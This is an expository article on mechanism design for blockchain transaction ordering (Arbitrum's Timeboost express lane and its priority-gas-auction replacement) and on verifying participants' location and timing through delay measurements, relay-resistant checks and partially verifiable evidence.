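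Whether traders prefer paying the sequencer to buying speed depends on the cost of the next millisecond. In the example, the first millisecond bought from the sequencer costs 0.2 cents, but a trader who has already bought 400 ms pays about 5 cents for another. Mamageishvili and colleagues calculate how traders would divide their spending if getting a transaction to the sequencer within t ms of the news cost 1/t dollars, so that 10 ms costs 10 cents and 1 ms costs $1. If g is one second, traders with values below about 25 cents pay only for speed, but payments to the sequencer still make up more than three-quarters of total spending. If g is ten seconds, that share rises to over 90%.

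Traders spend as much in total as they would in a pure speed race, but the network receives most of the money and can use it, for example, to lower fees. The drawback of a large g is that a transaction without a payment must wait that long for its final place. The calculation also assumes that traders buy speed after they see what an opportunity is worth. For firms that must build their connections in advance, *Buying Time* derives their bids but not how much speed they would buy.

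### An express lane for one minute at a time

Arbitrum adopted a different design under the same name, Timeboost, on 17 April 2025. Traders bid for a head start throughout a minute of trading instead of attaching a payment to each transaction.

1. Bidders submit sealed bids. Arbitrum's *How to use Timeboost* sets the default length of a round at 60 seconds and closes its auction 15 seconds before it starts, which leaves time to record the result.
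2. The sale is a second-price auction with a minimum price, originally 0.001 ETH, or about $3.
3. During the round, only the winner can use the express lane. The sequencer holds all other transactions for 200 ms, a delay that the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation of token holders that governs the network, can change, according to Arbitrum's *Timeboost FAQ*.
4. Within each lane, transactions are still first come, first served.

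According to Arbitrum's *Timeboost for Orbit chains*, the sequencer does not delay anyone if nobody buys the lane. The winner may also pass its access on to others, which later became important.

Suppose the winner's transaction reaches the sequencer 60 ms after a price jump, and a rival closer to the sequencer needs only 5 ms. The rival's transaction is then delayed by 200 ms and takes effect after 205 ms, so the winner is first. A winner who needed 210 ms would lose. Traders without the express lane also still race one another for any opportunity the winner misses. Offchain Labs' *Debunking Common Misconceptions About Timeboost* acknowledges that network distance and processing time still affect the winner.

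Capponi and Zhu predict that the auction reduces total effort but increases the winner's. Suppose random delays average 100 ms. If the winner sends one copy of a transaction, the 200 ms head start cuts its rivals' combined chance of success to 14% of what it would be without the head start. If the winner sends two copies, the head start cuts that chance to 2% of what it would be. The head start makes extra copies more valuable to the winner and less valuable to the losers, who cut back by more than the winner adds.

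A second-price auction would be truthful here if each bidder knew what the minute of lane access was worth to it, but that value depends mostly on how prices will move, so it is similar for all bidders and none of them knows it in advance. The bidder with the most optimistic forecast tends to win, so a bidder who always bids its full forecast risks paying too much. The standard advice is to bid what the minute would be worth if the strongest rival had made the same forecast. Following it requires some knowledge of how rivals forecast, which a truthful auction is supposed to make unnecessary.

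### How well bidders predicted the next minute

In *TimeBoost*, Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) compared bids with profits in 43,248 rounds from August 2025. They could not see how firms traded on other exchanges, so they valued each express-lane trade at the Binance price five seconds later.

Two trading firms, Wintermute and Selini Capital, won 97% of these rounds. By this measure, they made about $1.07 million and paid $579,000 for the lane, or 54% of their profit. Excluding loss-making trades, which the firms may have made for other reasons, doubles the profit to $2.14 million and lowers the share to 27%.

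Bidders could tell when the market was active, but not which minutes would be profitable. For the main ether pools, the price paid explained only 3% of the minute-to-minute variation in profit, while the size of ether's price move during the minute explained 33%. Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*, found that bids predict profits much better over longer periods, with a rank correlation of 0.8 for whole hours but below 0.5 for single minutes.

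### Revenue, winners and failed transactions

*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) has the longest record of Timeboost. Its updated version covers the first year, to 13 April 2026.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Auctions | 494,608 |
| Average bids per auction | 2.43 |
| Rounds won by the top three | 99.74% |
| Revenue for the Arbitrum DAO | 2,443 ETH, about $7.1 million |
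| Blocks in which the winner used the lane | 10.7% on average |
| Express-lane transactions that failed | 30.5% of 48.5 million |

The top three buyers of the express lane were Selini, Wintermute and Kairos, a service that resells access to it. A dominant bidder must keep outbidding everyone else, as Offchain Labs had pointed out in response to fears of a monopoly. But the winner of a second-price auction pays only the second-highest bid, so this is cheap when rivals are weak.

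Offchain Labs also hoped the auction would reduce spam, meaning large numbers of failed transactions. Messias and Ferreira Torres conclude that it did not, since nearly a third of express-lane transactions still failed. But the share of all Arbitrum transactions that failed fell from 13.8% before the launch to 12.6% afterwards. Among transactions outside the express lane, about 11.8% failed.

A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the auction caused this fall, because trading conditions also changed. Capponi and Zhu therefore compare Arbitrum with similar networks that did not adopt Timeboost. They measure bursts of identical transactions, which are closer to the copies in their model than failed transactions in general are. Relative to the other networks, Arbitrum had fewer duplicates and more revenue after the launch, and traders without priority failed more often when several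 competed for the same opportunity.

The two studies are compatible. Traders who expect to lose have less reason to send copies, while the winner can still fail, for instance if a price moves before its transaction takes effect. The evidence suggests the auction reduced duplicate submissions without eliminating them. There is less evidence about spending on servers and connections, which leaves no public record.

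### When rivals buy from the same reseller

The winner holds the lane for a minute but uses it in only about a tenth of blocks. Kairos instead offers access for individual transactions. Its standard service collects transactions for about 100 ms, puts the most profitable first and sends the batch through the lane. This delay leaves customers with roughly half of the lane's head start. Kairos later added a faster subscription service for traders who exploit price differences between Arbitrum and conventional exchanges.

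For most of Timeboost's first year, Kairos won few rounds. On 12 February 2026, Wintermute and Selini largely stopped competing for the express lane and began using it through Kairos. Öz and colleagues tracked the result.

| Period in 2026 | Minimum price (ETH) | Rounds won by Kairos | Price paid as a share of the top bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 February | 0.001 | 1.4% | 62.7% |
| 12–18 February | 0.001 | 99.6% | 42.5% |
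| 18–25 February | 0.0075 | 46 of 194 | Too few rounds |
| 25 February–12 March | 0.001 | 78.4% | 14.8% |

Suppose two firms value a minute of express lane access at 0.010 and 0.008 ETH. If they bid against each other, the winner pays 0.008. If both buy through the reseller Kairos and bid only 0.002 themselves, Kairos gets the lane for 0.002, and the three can share the 0.006 that the DAO would otherwise have received. The second-price rule gives a firm acting alone no reason to misstate its value, but it doesn't stop two firms from both bidding low when they share the gain from the reseller's lower price.

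Öz and colleagues consider two more favourable explanations, but weaker competition fits the data best. Reselling in small pieces could bring in new traders, and buying at the last moment could give access to whoever has just found an opportunity. Either should have raised total profits from the lane, but profits stayed about the same, and the same two firms made most of the trades. There is no direct evidence of an agreement, and because the two firms pay Kairos privately, outsiders don't know how they divide the savings.

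The switch did not reduce demand for speed. The same researchers report in *When Ahead-of-Time Allocation Fails* that the two firms used both lanes before the switch but relied almost entirely on the fast one afterwards. Sharing the fast lane may have moved part of the race into it. Messias and Ferreira Torres found that 40.8% of the transactions sent through Kairos failed, compared with 32.1% of Wintermute's own. In one block, four of the six transactions Kairos forwarded failed. All six succeeded when the researchers replayed each one alone at the start of the block, which suggests that Kairos had not checked whether they conflicted.

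For about seven hours on 17–18 February, an unidentified newcomer raised the price Kairos paid for the lane. Kairos was bidding 0.004 ETH almost every minute, and the newcomer bid 0.00397. The newcomer rarely won, but Kairos had to pay nearly its full bid. Anyone can do this to a winner whose bids are predictable, at the risk of having to buy the lane if the winner bids less.

Offchain Labs first responded by multiplying the minimum price by 7.5. In the following week, only 194 of roughly 10,000 rounds attracted a bid, and it restored the old minimum. From 27 April, it recalculated the minimum every round in response to the market, as its *Announcement of Dynamic Reserve Price Change* (2026) explains. A well-chosen minimum can substitute for a missing rival bidder, but the seller then has to forecast the value of each minute, which the bidders had found difficult.

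### Fees for each transaction

In June 2026, Offchain Labs proposed abandoning the express lane. Its proposal, *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), credits Timeboost with new revenue and fairer treatment of users, but says too few firms took part, which it blames on the cost of building software to bid on a whole minute in advance. In the discussion, one trader objected that software was not the main obstacle, arguing that a firm with far more capital can make more trades in the same minute, so the lane is always worth more to it and smaller traders have no reason to bid.

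Entropy, a firm that advises the DAO, supported the change. It reported that Timeboost's revenue had dropped to about $2 million a year, compared with more than $6 million in 2025 according to the Arbitrum Foundation's 2025 transparency report. Entropy also found that 87% of arbitrage between decentralised exchanges on Arbitrum bypassed the express lane. In March 2026, Timeboost captured 1.74% of the revenue from such trades, while fees on Base, a similar network, captured 7.34%.

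The replacement, a priority gas auction, has been running on Arbitrum's main network since 23 September 2026, according to Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61* (2026). Traders attach a fee to each transaction. The sequencer collects transactions for 125 ms, then orders them from highest fee to lowest, breaking ties by arrival time. To protect users who pay no fee, every transaction still waiting after a round gains priority as if its fee had risen by a quarter of the last successful fee, according to Arbitrum's *Introduction to PGA (Priority Gas Auctions)*. If that fee stays constant, a transaction that pays nothing has the same priority after four rounds, or half a second, as a new transaction offering that fee.

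Traders no longer have to forecast what a minute of access will be worth or buy access from a reseller. But they pay what they bid, so the auction is not truthful. According to the proposal, collusion is harder when traders compete over every transaction. The studies of Timeboost end before the switch, so they cannot test this claim.

*Buying Time* warned in 2023 that short, fixed rounds still reward speed. As in batch auctions on a stock exchange, a faster trader can exploit news that arrives just before a round closes, and this happens more often when rounds are shorter. In 125 ms rounds, a trader who is 5 ms faster than its rival has 4% of opportunities to itself and can win them without paying any extra fee. Offchain Labs may shorten the rounds to as little as 25 ms during the first two years, which would raise that share to 20%.

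Under the original scoring rule, both traders would have up to g to respond to every opportunity, though the slower one would have to pay more to overcome its delay. The express lane gave its winner a 200 ms head start over rivals, but a faster winner could use more of it. All three designs charge for priority, so the network receives money that traders might otherwise spend on speed or failed copies. Traders still gain from a server closer to the sequencer under all three.

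## Proving where a participant is and when it sent a message

Arbitrum's sequencer detects which transaction arrives first, so it does not need to know where a trader's server is. Other mechanisms use location or sending time directly. Alqithami's bandwidth auction needs a trustworthy party to set each bidder's slack, and several blockchain projects pay people to run servers or wireless hotspots in particular places. Some participants would gain from claiming a false location, so the operator has to measure where they are.

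### Distance from delay

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a message that goes out and comes back within 1 ms has travelled at most 100 km each way. To use this limit, an observer sends a participant a random number and times how long it takes to get the number back, signed with the participant's secret key. The participant cannot sign the number before seeing it, but it can delay its reply for as long as it likes.

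Participants can therefore look farther away than they are, but not closer. A reply after 5 ms proves that the participant is within 500 km, but a reply after 50 ms proves very little, since the participant may be far away, have a slow connection or be delaying its reply. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls this "one-sided evidence".

It is much easier to disprove a claimed location this way than to find the true one. In August 2026, Ye, Ryan and colleagues timed connections from 289,746 internet addresses, using 42 observers in 29 countries (*Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, 2026). They checked 113,655 of these addresses against two commercial databases and found that 6,852 could not be where at least one database placed them. But when three or four observers had timed an address, the area where it could be had a median radius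 of 7,442 km. With 20 or more observers, the median was still 427 km.

### Readings that only one location can explain

Observers may also have reasons to lie. Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure*, ask when a mechanism can get honest reports from everyone. Their model has at least two observers and a source, which knows a fact x, such as its own location, that nobody else can check directly. The source chooses how to manipulate the observers' readings, within limits that depend on x. The observers take their readings, then everyone reports to the mechanism, which pays them according to the reports.

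Let L(x) be the set of readings that a source at x can produce and that could also plausibly come from an honest source somewhere. If readings are random, L(x) contains probability distributions instead. The source is identifiable if L(x₁) and L(x₂) have nothing in common whenever x₁ and x₂ differ.

Suppose two observers stand on a line, at 0 and 10, and measure their distances from a source at 4. The source can make either measured distance longer, but not shorter.

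| Claimed location | Distance from 0 | Distance from 10 | Can a source at 4 produce these readings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | Yes, by replying at once |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | No, it would have to shorten 6 to 3 |
| 17 | 17 | 7 | Yes, by adding 13 and 1 |
| −5 | 5 | 15 | Yes, by adding 1 and 9 |

The source can pass as any location from 16 upwards or from −4 downwards, but not as any other location between the observers. If the operator knows that the source is between 0 and 10, readings of 17 and 7 show that it is cheating. Otherwise, the operator cannot identify the source and has to move the observers farther out.

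Milionis and colleagues prove that no mechanism can make honesty strictly best for a source that is not identifiable. Readings of 17 and 7 may come from an honest source at 17, or from a source at 4 that has delayed its replies. The mechanism receives the same readings in both cases, so it must offer the same payment for each report. It therefore cannot make honesty strictly best in both cases, because that would require paying more for the report "17" than for "4" in the first case and less in the second.

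This proof requires the source at 4 to prefer saying "4" even after it has faked the readings for 17. An operator who only wants to discourage faking can instead penalise delay. Suppose a source whose readings match its stated location earns 100 minus the sum of the two distances. A source at 4 earns 90 by being honest and 76 by passing as 17. A source at 17 earns 76 by being honest and could only pass as being somewhere that earns it less. If the observers are honest, the source is too, even outside their span. As with the ferry company's prices, a change that is possible in only one direction does no harm if it never benefits whoever makes it. The delay-weighted bandwidth auction lacks this protection because it favours bidders who seem farther away.

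### Surrounding the source

The condition for identifiability is that the source lies inside the convex hull of the observers on a map, which is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them all. Milionis and colleagues prove this with algebra, but a drawing is enough to show it.

Suppose the source is at A and claims to be at a different point B inside the rubber band. The line that crosses the segment AB at its midpoint, at right angles, separates the points closer to A from the points closer to B. If every observer were on A's side or on the line itself, the whole rubber band would be too, and B would be outside it. At least one observer must therefore be on B's side. To support its claim, the source would have to appear closer to that observer than it really is, which it cannot do.

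If A is outside the rubber band, some line separates it from all the observers. Moving from A directly away from this line increases the distance to every observer. A source at A can therefore pretend to be farther out in that direction by delaying its replies, so its location can't be identified unless the operator can rule out those points in advance.

The first half of the argument works wherever A is. A source at 4 can pass as one at 17, but not the reverse. An operator who pays only for locations inside the rubber band therefore does not need to know beforehand that the source is there, because a source outside cannot pass as one inside, and a source inside gains nothing by pretending to be outside.

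In practice, cables bend and routers add delay, so an operator has to accept readings that are slightly too long. This lets a source misstate its position. If the operator accepts errors of up to 2, a source at 4, with readings of 4 and 6, can pass as being at 6, where the readings should be 6 and 4. It adds 2 to the first reading, and the operator accepts the second because it is only 2 too long.

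### Paying observers to be honest

When the source is identifiable, Milionis and colleagues obtain honest reports by scoring participants against one another:

1. Each observer reports its reading.
2. The source reports its location and how likely each combination of readings is.
3. Each observer sees the source's report and names the location it implies. It also states how likely its own reading was, and predicts the reading of a randomly chosen partner.

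The source earns a score for its predictions, plus a bonus of 1 if all the observers name the location it reported. The score must be a strictly proper scoring rule, so that the source gets its highest average score only by stating its true beliefs. Suppose a reading will be short with probability 0.7, and a source that gives this a probability of r scores 1 − (1 − r)² if the reading is short and 1 − r² if it is long. Answering 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, compared with 0.70 for answering 1.

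Observer i, with partner j, earns

**log(qᵢ/πⱼ) − |log(qⱼπⱼ/(qᵢπᵢ))|**,

plus 1 if all the observers name the same location. Here qᵢ is the probability that i gave to the reading j reported, and πᵢ is how likely i said its own reading was. The first term rewards i for predicting j's reading better than its general frequency would. The second is a penalty for inconsistency. Both qᵢπᵢ and qⱼπⱼ should equal the probability of that pair of readings, so two honest observers pay no penalty.

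For example, suppose each reading is equally likely to be short or long, and two observers' readings match 80% of the time. Excluding the bonus, an honest observer with an honest partner earns 0.19 on average. An observer who reports the wrong reading but answers the other questions honestly earns −1.19. It can raise this to −0.26 by changing those answers to fit the false reading, but that is still less than it would earn by being honest.

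Honesty is a strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that each participant does strictly better on average by being honest if the others are. This guarantee is weaker than that of a second-price auction, where honesty is best whatever the others do. The observers could also all give the same uninformative answer, and then nobody might gain by being the only honest one. Milionis and colleagues show that some honest equilibrium always pays the group more in total than any less informative one, which makes honesty attractive but does not guarantee it.

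They also argue that honesty becomes the only equilibrium if there is any chance that one observer is always honest. An operator could arrange this by running an observer itself, so that anyone who lies risks being paired with it. The proof compares a liar's earnings with what it would earn if everybody were honest. It does not show that one observer would gain by switching to honesty while the others kept lying, which is necessary to establish the claim. An observer with a 99.9% chance of being paired with another liar may still prefer to go along with the lie.

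Another assumption of the model is that participants care only about these payments. If a false location is worth 20 to a bidder, the operator has to raise the bonus for agreement above 20. Observers who are rival bidders also gain or lose depending on where the source appears to be, so they may need larger rewards too.

### Bandwidth

The same approach gives a weaker result for internet speed. A source can slow its connection down during a test but cannot exceed its true capacity, and an observer cannot measure more than its own route can carry. If no observer can measure more than 100 megabits a second, sources with capacities of 200 and 500 megabits a second look the same, so the source is not identifiable.

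Milionis and colleagues show that the scoring mechanism can still stop sources from overstating their speed, as long as the observers are honest and at least one of them can sometimes see the full speed. The mechanism may not stop sources from understating their speed, but this matters less where networks pay more for faster connections.

A speed test also shows only the bandwidth available during the test. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) proposes a network that repeats its test every six hours and requires at least 90% of the declared bandwidth. A source that promised the same capacity to two customers might pass every test and still fail to deliver it to one of them between tests.

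### When the source has friends among the observers

Suppose the observer at 10 is working with the source at 4. That observer can report any distance, so only the reading from the observer at 0 limits what the source can claim. The source delays its reply to the observer at 0 until its distance looks like 7, and the observer at 10 reports a distance of 3. Together they have faked a location at 7, between the two observers.

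Milionis and colleagues prove that honest reporting is possible only if the observers who aren't colluding could identify the source by themselves. With two observers at each end of the line, this condition holds even if one of them colludes. But the mechanism in the proof ignores the colluding observers, so the operator has to know which ones they are.

A source may also run its own observers, which blockchain projects call self-dealing. Buyers in a referral network can cheat in a similar way by creating false accounts. If anyone can become an observer, the source can add as many as it needs, and no reward system based only on reports can prevent this. The operator has to restrict who can observe, or find some observers it trusts for other reasons.

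### How accurate measurement is

In *BFT-PoLoc*, Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024) built a system to check a participant's claimed location, assuming that only a limited share of observers are dishonest. Each observer exchanges signed messages with the participant and converts the shortest delay into a maximum distance. The system uses these distances to calculate how far the participant could be from its claimed location, discarding the tightest limits in each direction to tolerate dishonest observers.

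The researchers, who worked at the company Witness Chain, tested whether the system could tell if a participant was in the United States. They used 450 volunteers' measurement devices in the country as honest participants. For dishonest participants, they used 206 devices in Canada, Mexico, Puerto Rico and Cuba, with false claimed locations in the US. The system rejected any participant that could have been more than 1,000 km from its claimed location.

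| Observers | Honest participants confirmed to within 100 km | Honest participants wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% | about 20% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 15% |
| 450 | about 45% | about 5% |

This limit caught all 206 false claims. Raising it to 1,500 km reduced wrongful rejections to 2% with 450 observers, but let a tenth of the false claims through. Adding delay would not have helped the dishonest participants, because a slow reply counts against a claim. This also hurts honest participants with poor connections, because the system can't distinguish them from dishonest ones.

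Dishonest observers make these errors more common. With 450 observers, allowing for 2% of them to be dishonest raised the error rate for honest participants from 5% to about 12%.

The system gets much of its accuracy by assuming that messages travel no faster than those it has timed on real routes. If it had relied only on the speed of light in fibre, it would have rejected about a third of honest participants instead of 5%. But a participant with an unusually fast route can violate this assumption. Ye and colleagues calibrated their distances in a similar way and found no possible location for 11% of the addresses timed by at least three observers, and for 36% of those timed by 20 or more.

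Accuracy also depends on having an observer nearby. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, 168 measurement devices placed one rented computer within 44 km of its data centre, while 167 placed another only within 270 km. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* proposes a test with a tolerance of 50 km, which would be hard to pass on timing alone. The proposal also uses nearby Wi-Fi signals and trusted hardware.

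Operators must also know where the observers are. Another device in the first measurement reported the wrong location, and its reading was physically impossible. According to *Lost in the Prefix* (2026), about 1.5% of devices in RIPE Atlas, the volunteer network behind these measurements, misreport their location.

### Relays and stolen keys

A signed reply shows where the signing key is, but the rest of the participant's equipment may be elsewhere. Sheng and colleagues tested eight participants in Europe and South America who sent their traffic through a server in the US. The detour only added delay, which made them easier to catch. If they had copied their keys to the server, the server could have replied for them.

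Verifying a chip's location has become a practical problem because the US restricts exports of advanced AI chips and wants to know where they end up. A manufacturer can lock the key inside the chip to prevent copying. A smuggler can still carry out a relay attack by forwarding messages between a chip abroad and an approved location. The relay adds delay, but the operator may not notice if the timing of honest replies also varies.

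Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, estimate how long a relay can be before it stands out. If the fastest honest reply takes T₀ ms and the operator accepts replies of up to T ms, a relay can hide about

**100 × (T − T₀) km**

of fibre. They simulated chips that contain their own 5G radio and reply through a nearby base station.

| | Ordinary 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest reply | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
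| Slowest reply accepted | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Relay that could hide, by the formula | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Shortest simulated relay with every reply rejected | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The operator sets the time limit so that one honest reply in a thousand arrives too late. Repeating the test helps distinguish chance delays from cheating. When the operator flagged any chip with at least nine late replies in 1,000, it caught all 20 chips behind a 100 km relay and 14 of the 20 behind a 50 km relay, and it flagged none of the 20 honest chips.

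These results are for a single chip with no other traffic on the network. The design also relies on a tamper-proof chip package and a base station run by a licensed carrier rather than the chip's owner.

Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware rather than by its key. They recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

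*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that timing checks backed by physical inspections are the most feasible way to track AI chips, despite significant shortcomings. It recommends that a trusted third party run the observers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Inspections can also fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment alleging that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers.

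### Measuring metres instead of kilometres

Thieves can use relays to open a car while its key is inside the owner's house, or to pay with a contactless card that is still in someone's pocket. Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced distance bounding in 1994 to stop such attacks, according to *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026). A radio signal travels 300 m in a microsecond, or 150 m there and back, so if the key's response time is uncertain by one microsecond, its distance is uncertain by 150 m.

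Distance-bounding protocols therefore make the reply as simple as possible. The car and the key first exchange random numbers and use a shared secret to prepare the answers. The car then sends a rapid series of challenges, which may be single bits, and the key looks up each reply. A key that is too far away would have to answer before the challenge arrived. With a 50% chance of guessing each answer correctly, it would pass 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. If the car allows up to two wrong answers because of possible radio interference, the chance rises to about one in 5,000.

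Signal strength is a poor substitute for round-trip time when checking a participant's distance, because an attacker can appear closer by using a stronger transmitter. In simulations for *Privacy-Preserving and Secure Spectrum Sharing for Database-Driven Cognitive Radio Networks* (2026), relay attacks succeeded more often when the distance check gave more weight to signal strength and less to round-trip time.

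Researchers are also testing challenges that use quantum states, which an accomplice cannot copy and pass on. The equipment in *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* (2026) had a total delay of about 431 nanoseconds, equivalent to a position uncertainty of about 65 m.

### Clocks that participants can influence

An observer needs only its own clock to time a round trip. An operator who wants to know when a bidder sent a message has to compare two clocks, and any difference between them adds error to the result. *GeoShield* (2025), which measures delays between computers that may be faulty, therefore adds the largest possible clock difference to its error bound.

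Computers usually set their clocks from a time server. Network Time Security, an internet standard, authenticates the server's replies so that nobody can forge them, but it cannot stop somebody from delaying a message. The computer sets its clock as if the request and the reply took equally long, so an added delay in one direction shifts the clock by half the delay.

Suppose a bidder's trusted device is 20 ms from the time server in each direction, and the bidder delays the device's request to the server by 30 ms. The device measures a round trip of 70 ms and sets its clock as if the reply took half of that, 35 ms, when it took 20. Its clock is now 15 ms fast, so the device, though working correctly, will sign bids with a time 15 ms too late. In the delay-weighted auction with λ = 0.05 per ms, this would more than double the bidder's score. The operator can detect this by recording when bids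 arrive, because the bid would seem to have travelled faster than its route allows.

Roughtime, a protocol that Google engineers designed, makes dishonest time servers easier to expose. A computer asks several servers in turn and includes each signed answer in its next question. If one server gives the wrong time, the chain of signatures proves it. Roughtime is meant to be accurate only to within seconds, which is enough to tell whether a security certificate has expired but not which of two bids came first.

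### What a receipt cannot show

Yesmukhanov and Tlessova (2026) point out in *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* that a timestamp on a finished piece of work, even from a perfect clock, shows when someone published it, not when they began. They recommend including in the work a random number that nobody could have known before a certain moment. If an auctioneer publishes such a number at noon and receives a signed bid containing it 50 ms later, the bidder must have signed the bid within those 50 ms.

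| Evidence | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fast signed reply | The key is within a certain distance | Where the participant's other equipment is |
| Readings from observers on all sides | The key is near the stated location | Whether the observers are colluding with the participant |
| Reply from a key locked in a chip | Which chip replied, if nobody has extracted the key | Who controls the chip |
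| New public number in a signed bid | The bidder signed after the number came out | When the bidder decided what to bid |
| Signed receipt from a trusted gateway | The bid had arrived by a certain time | When the bidder could have sent it |

Suppose two bidders connect to the same gateway from the same building. One knows its value at noon but waits 10 ms before bidding. The other learns its value 10 ms after noon and bids at once. Both bids arrive at the same moment with valid signatures, and the gateway's records differ only in the names and amounts. A trusted device in the building could show when each bidder entered its bid, but not when the bidder knew its value. The auctioneer therefore cannot penalise the bidder who waited without also penalising the one who did not.

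## How much checking is enough

Most checks rule out some false claims and miss others. In the last example, the auctioneer could tell that neither bidder was bidding from another continent, but not which one had waited. A designer needs to know what an auction can achieve when only some lies are possible, and how often those lies must be caught.

### The revelation principle

A designer could use any rules, including several rounds of bidding or forms that everyone fills in falsely. The revelation principle makes most of these unnecessary. If people can make any claim, a mechanism that asks for their private facts and makes honesty their best choice can achieve whatever any other mechanism can.

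In the proof, the new mechanism bids on the bidders' behalf. Suppose a bidder with value 80 does best to bid 60 in an auction where winners pay their own bids. Bidders now report their values to the new mechanism, which enters a bid of 60 for anyone who reports 80. If the bidder with value 80 reported 70 instead, the mechanism would enter the bid that is best for a value of 70. The bidder could have made that bid in the original auction, but 60 was better, so it reports 80. The ferry company's repaired timetable works the same way. Travellers ready at ten used to wait until eleven to pay 55, so the company now charges them 55 at ten.

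The new mechanism may also have equilibria in which people lie. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example in which two people each report 0 or 1, and both lose if exactly one of them lies. It is an equilibrium for both to be honest, but also for both to lie. The designer can remove the lying equilibrium by adding a third message that is always better than lying, but worse than honesty once nobody lies. A mechanism in which people can report only their private fact cannot remove it. Whitmeyer proves that the revelation principle holds in every setting only if the designer assumes that people will play the equilibrium the designer likes best. Lying equilibria matter less in a truthful auction, where honesty is a bidder's best choice even if others lie.

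### When some lies are impossible

Green and Laffont studied a model in which each type of person can send only certain messages, always including the truth (*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, 1986). They showed that the revelation principle still holds under the nested range condition, which requires that if type A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C.

Suppose B does best by posing as C, and A can pose as B. The honest version of the mechanism gives B the same result for saying "B", so A can now get that result by saying "B" too. Under the nested range condition, A could already have got it by posing as C and chose not to. Without the condition, A may have a new way to profit by lying.

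Waiting satisfies the condition, since a traveller who can wait from ten to eleven and from eleven to twelve can wait from ten to twelve. Checks that tolerate small errors usually violate it. If a location test overlooks errors of up to 50 km, a participant can pass as being 40 km from its true position, and someone who is really at that point can pass as being 40 km further on. But the first participant can't pass as being at the further point, because it is 80 km away.

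Suppose a theme park wants to admit children to a ride if they are at least 115 cm tall. Staff measure them against marks at 110, 115 and 120 cm, and the top mark also covers anyone taller. Thick-soled shoes add 5 cm.

| True height | Marks the child can show | Does the park want to admit the child? |
|---|---|---|
| 110 cm | 110, 115 | No |
| 115 cm | 115, 120 | Yes |
| 120 cm | 120 | Yes |

If staff admit everyone who reaches 115 cm, the smallest child can put on thick shoes and ride. If they require 120 cm, thick shoes make the 115 cm child tall enough to ride but leave the smallest child too short. This is the result the park wants, but it depends on the 115 cm child exaggerating. To get this result with every child showing their true height, staff would have to admit anyone who measures 115 cm, which would give the smallest child a reason to cheat. The possible lies are the same as in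 Green and Laffont's own example, which *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) sets out in full.

### Separating the claim from the evidence

Strausz restores the revelation principle by having the mechanism specify both the outcome and the evidence a person must show to get it. Staff ask each child's height, then tell a child who says "115" to put on thick shoes and reach the 120 cm mark. The smallest child gains nothing by saying "115", so all three children can be honest about their height.

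As Kephart (2017) points out in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, this does not tell the designer which evidence to demand from whom. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best mechanism is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This is true even when there are only two outcomes and everyone has the same preferences.

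The problem is simpler if people can present several pieces of evidence together. In *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability*, Deneckere and Severinov (2008) prove a version of the revelation principle for people who can send any combination of their available messages. In the park, staff could measure each child with and without thick shoes. The 115 cm child would measure 115 without them and 120 with them, a pair of results the smallest child cannot copy. Honesty then means showing all the evidence you have. The nested range condition holds automatically, because if A has all of B's evidence and B has all of C's, A has all of C's.

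A single round of messages may not be enough if people cannot present every combination of their evidence, for example because staff have time for only one measurement. The designer can then ask for a claim first and request particular evidence afterwards, as long as the designer can punish people who fail to produce it. Deneckere and Severinov find that a designer who cannot punish people this way can achieve more by having them reveal their evidence gradually, as in a debate.

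### A bidder who proves it is still there

A message sent at a particular time can also be evidence. Parkes gives an example with one item, two periods and one bidder, who values the item at $1. The bidder is either impatient and leaves after period 1, or patient and stays for both periods. An impatient bidder can claim to be patient, but cannot send messages after it leaves.

The seller charges $3 for the item in period 1 and refunds $2.01 to a buyer who sends a message in period 2. A patient bidder pays 99 cents overall and gains 1 cent. An impatient bidder would miss the refund and pay $3, so it does not buy.

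Suppose the seller instead asks the bidder for its type once, in period 1. To achieve the same result, the seller has to sell the item for 99 cents to anyone who says "patient". An impatient bidder would also say "patient" and gain 1 cent. The revelation principle fails because the new mechanism drops the second message, which only a patient bidder could send.

The seller can restore the revelation principle by requiring a "heartbeat", a message with no content that the bidder must send in every period of its reported stay. An impatient bidder who claims to be patient misses the second heartbeat and loses the refund. Jane's refund to tourists who were still there in hour 2 worked the same way. If bidders cannot report a departure later than their true one, the revelation principle holds without heartbeats.

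### What payments can repair

A designer may be able to pay people to be honest. In *Implementation with partial verification*, Singh and Wittman (2001) suggest that the nested range condition may be too restrictive, and study what a designer can do with compensating payments. They show that partial checks can also let a buyer and seller trade efficiently when they otherwise couldn't.

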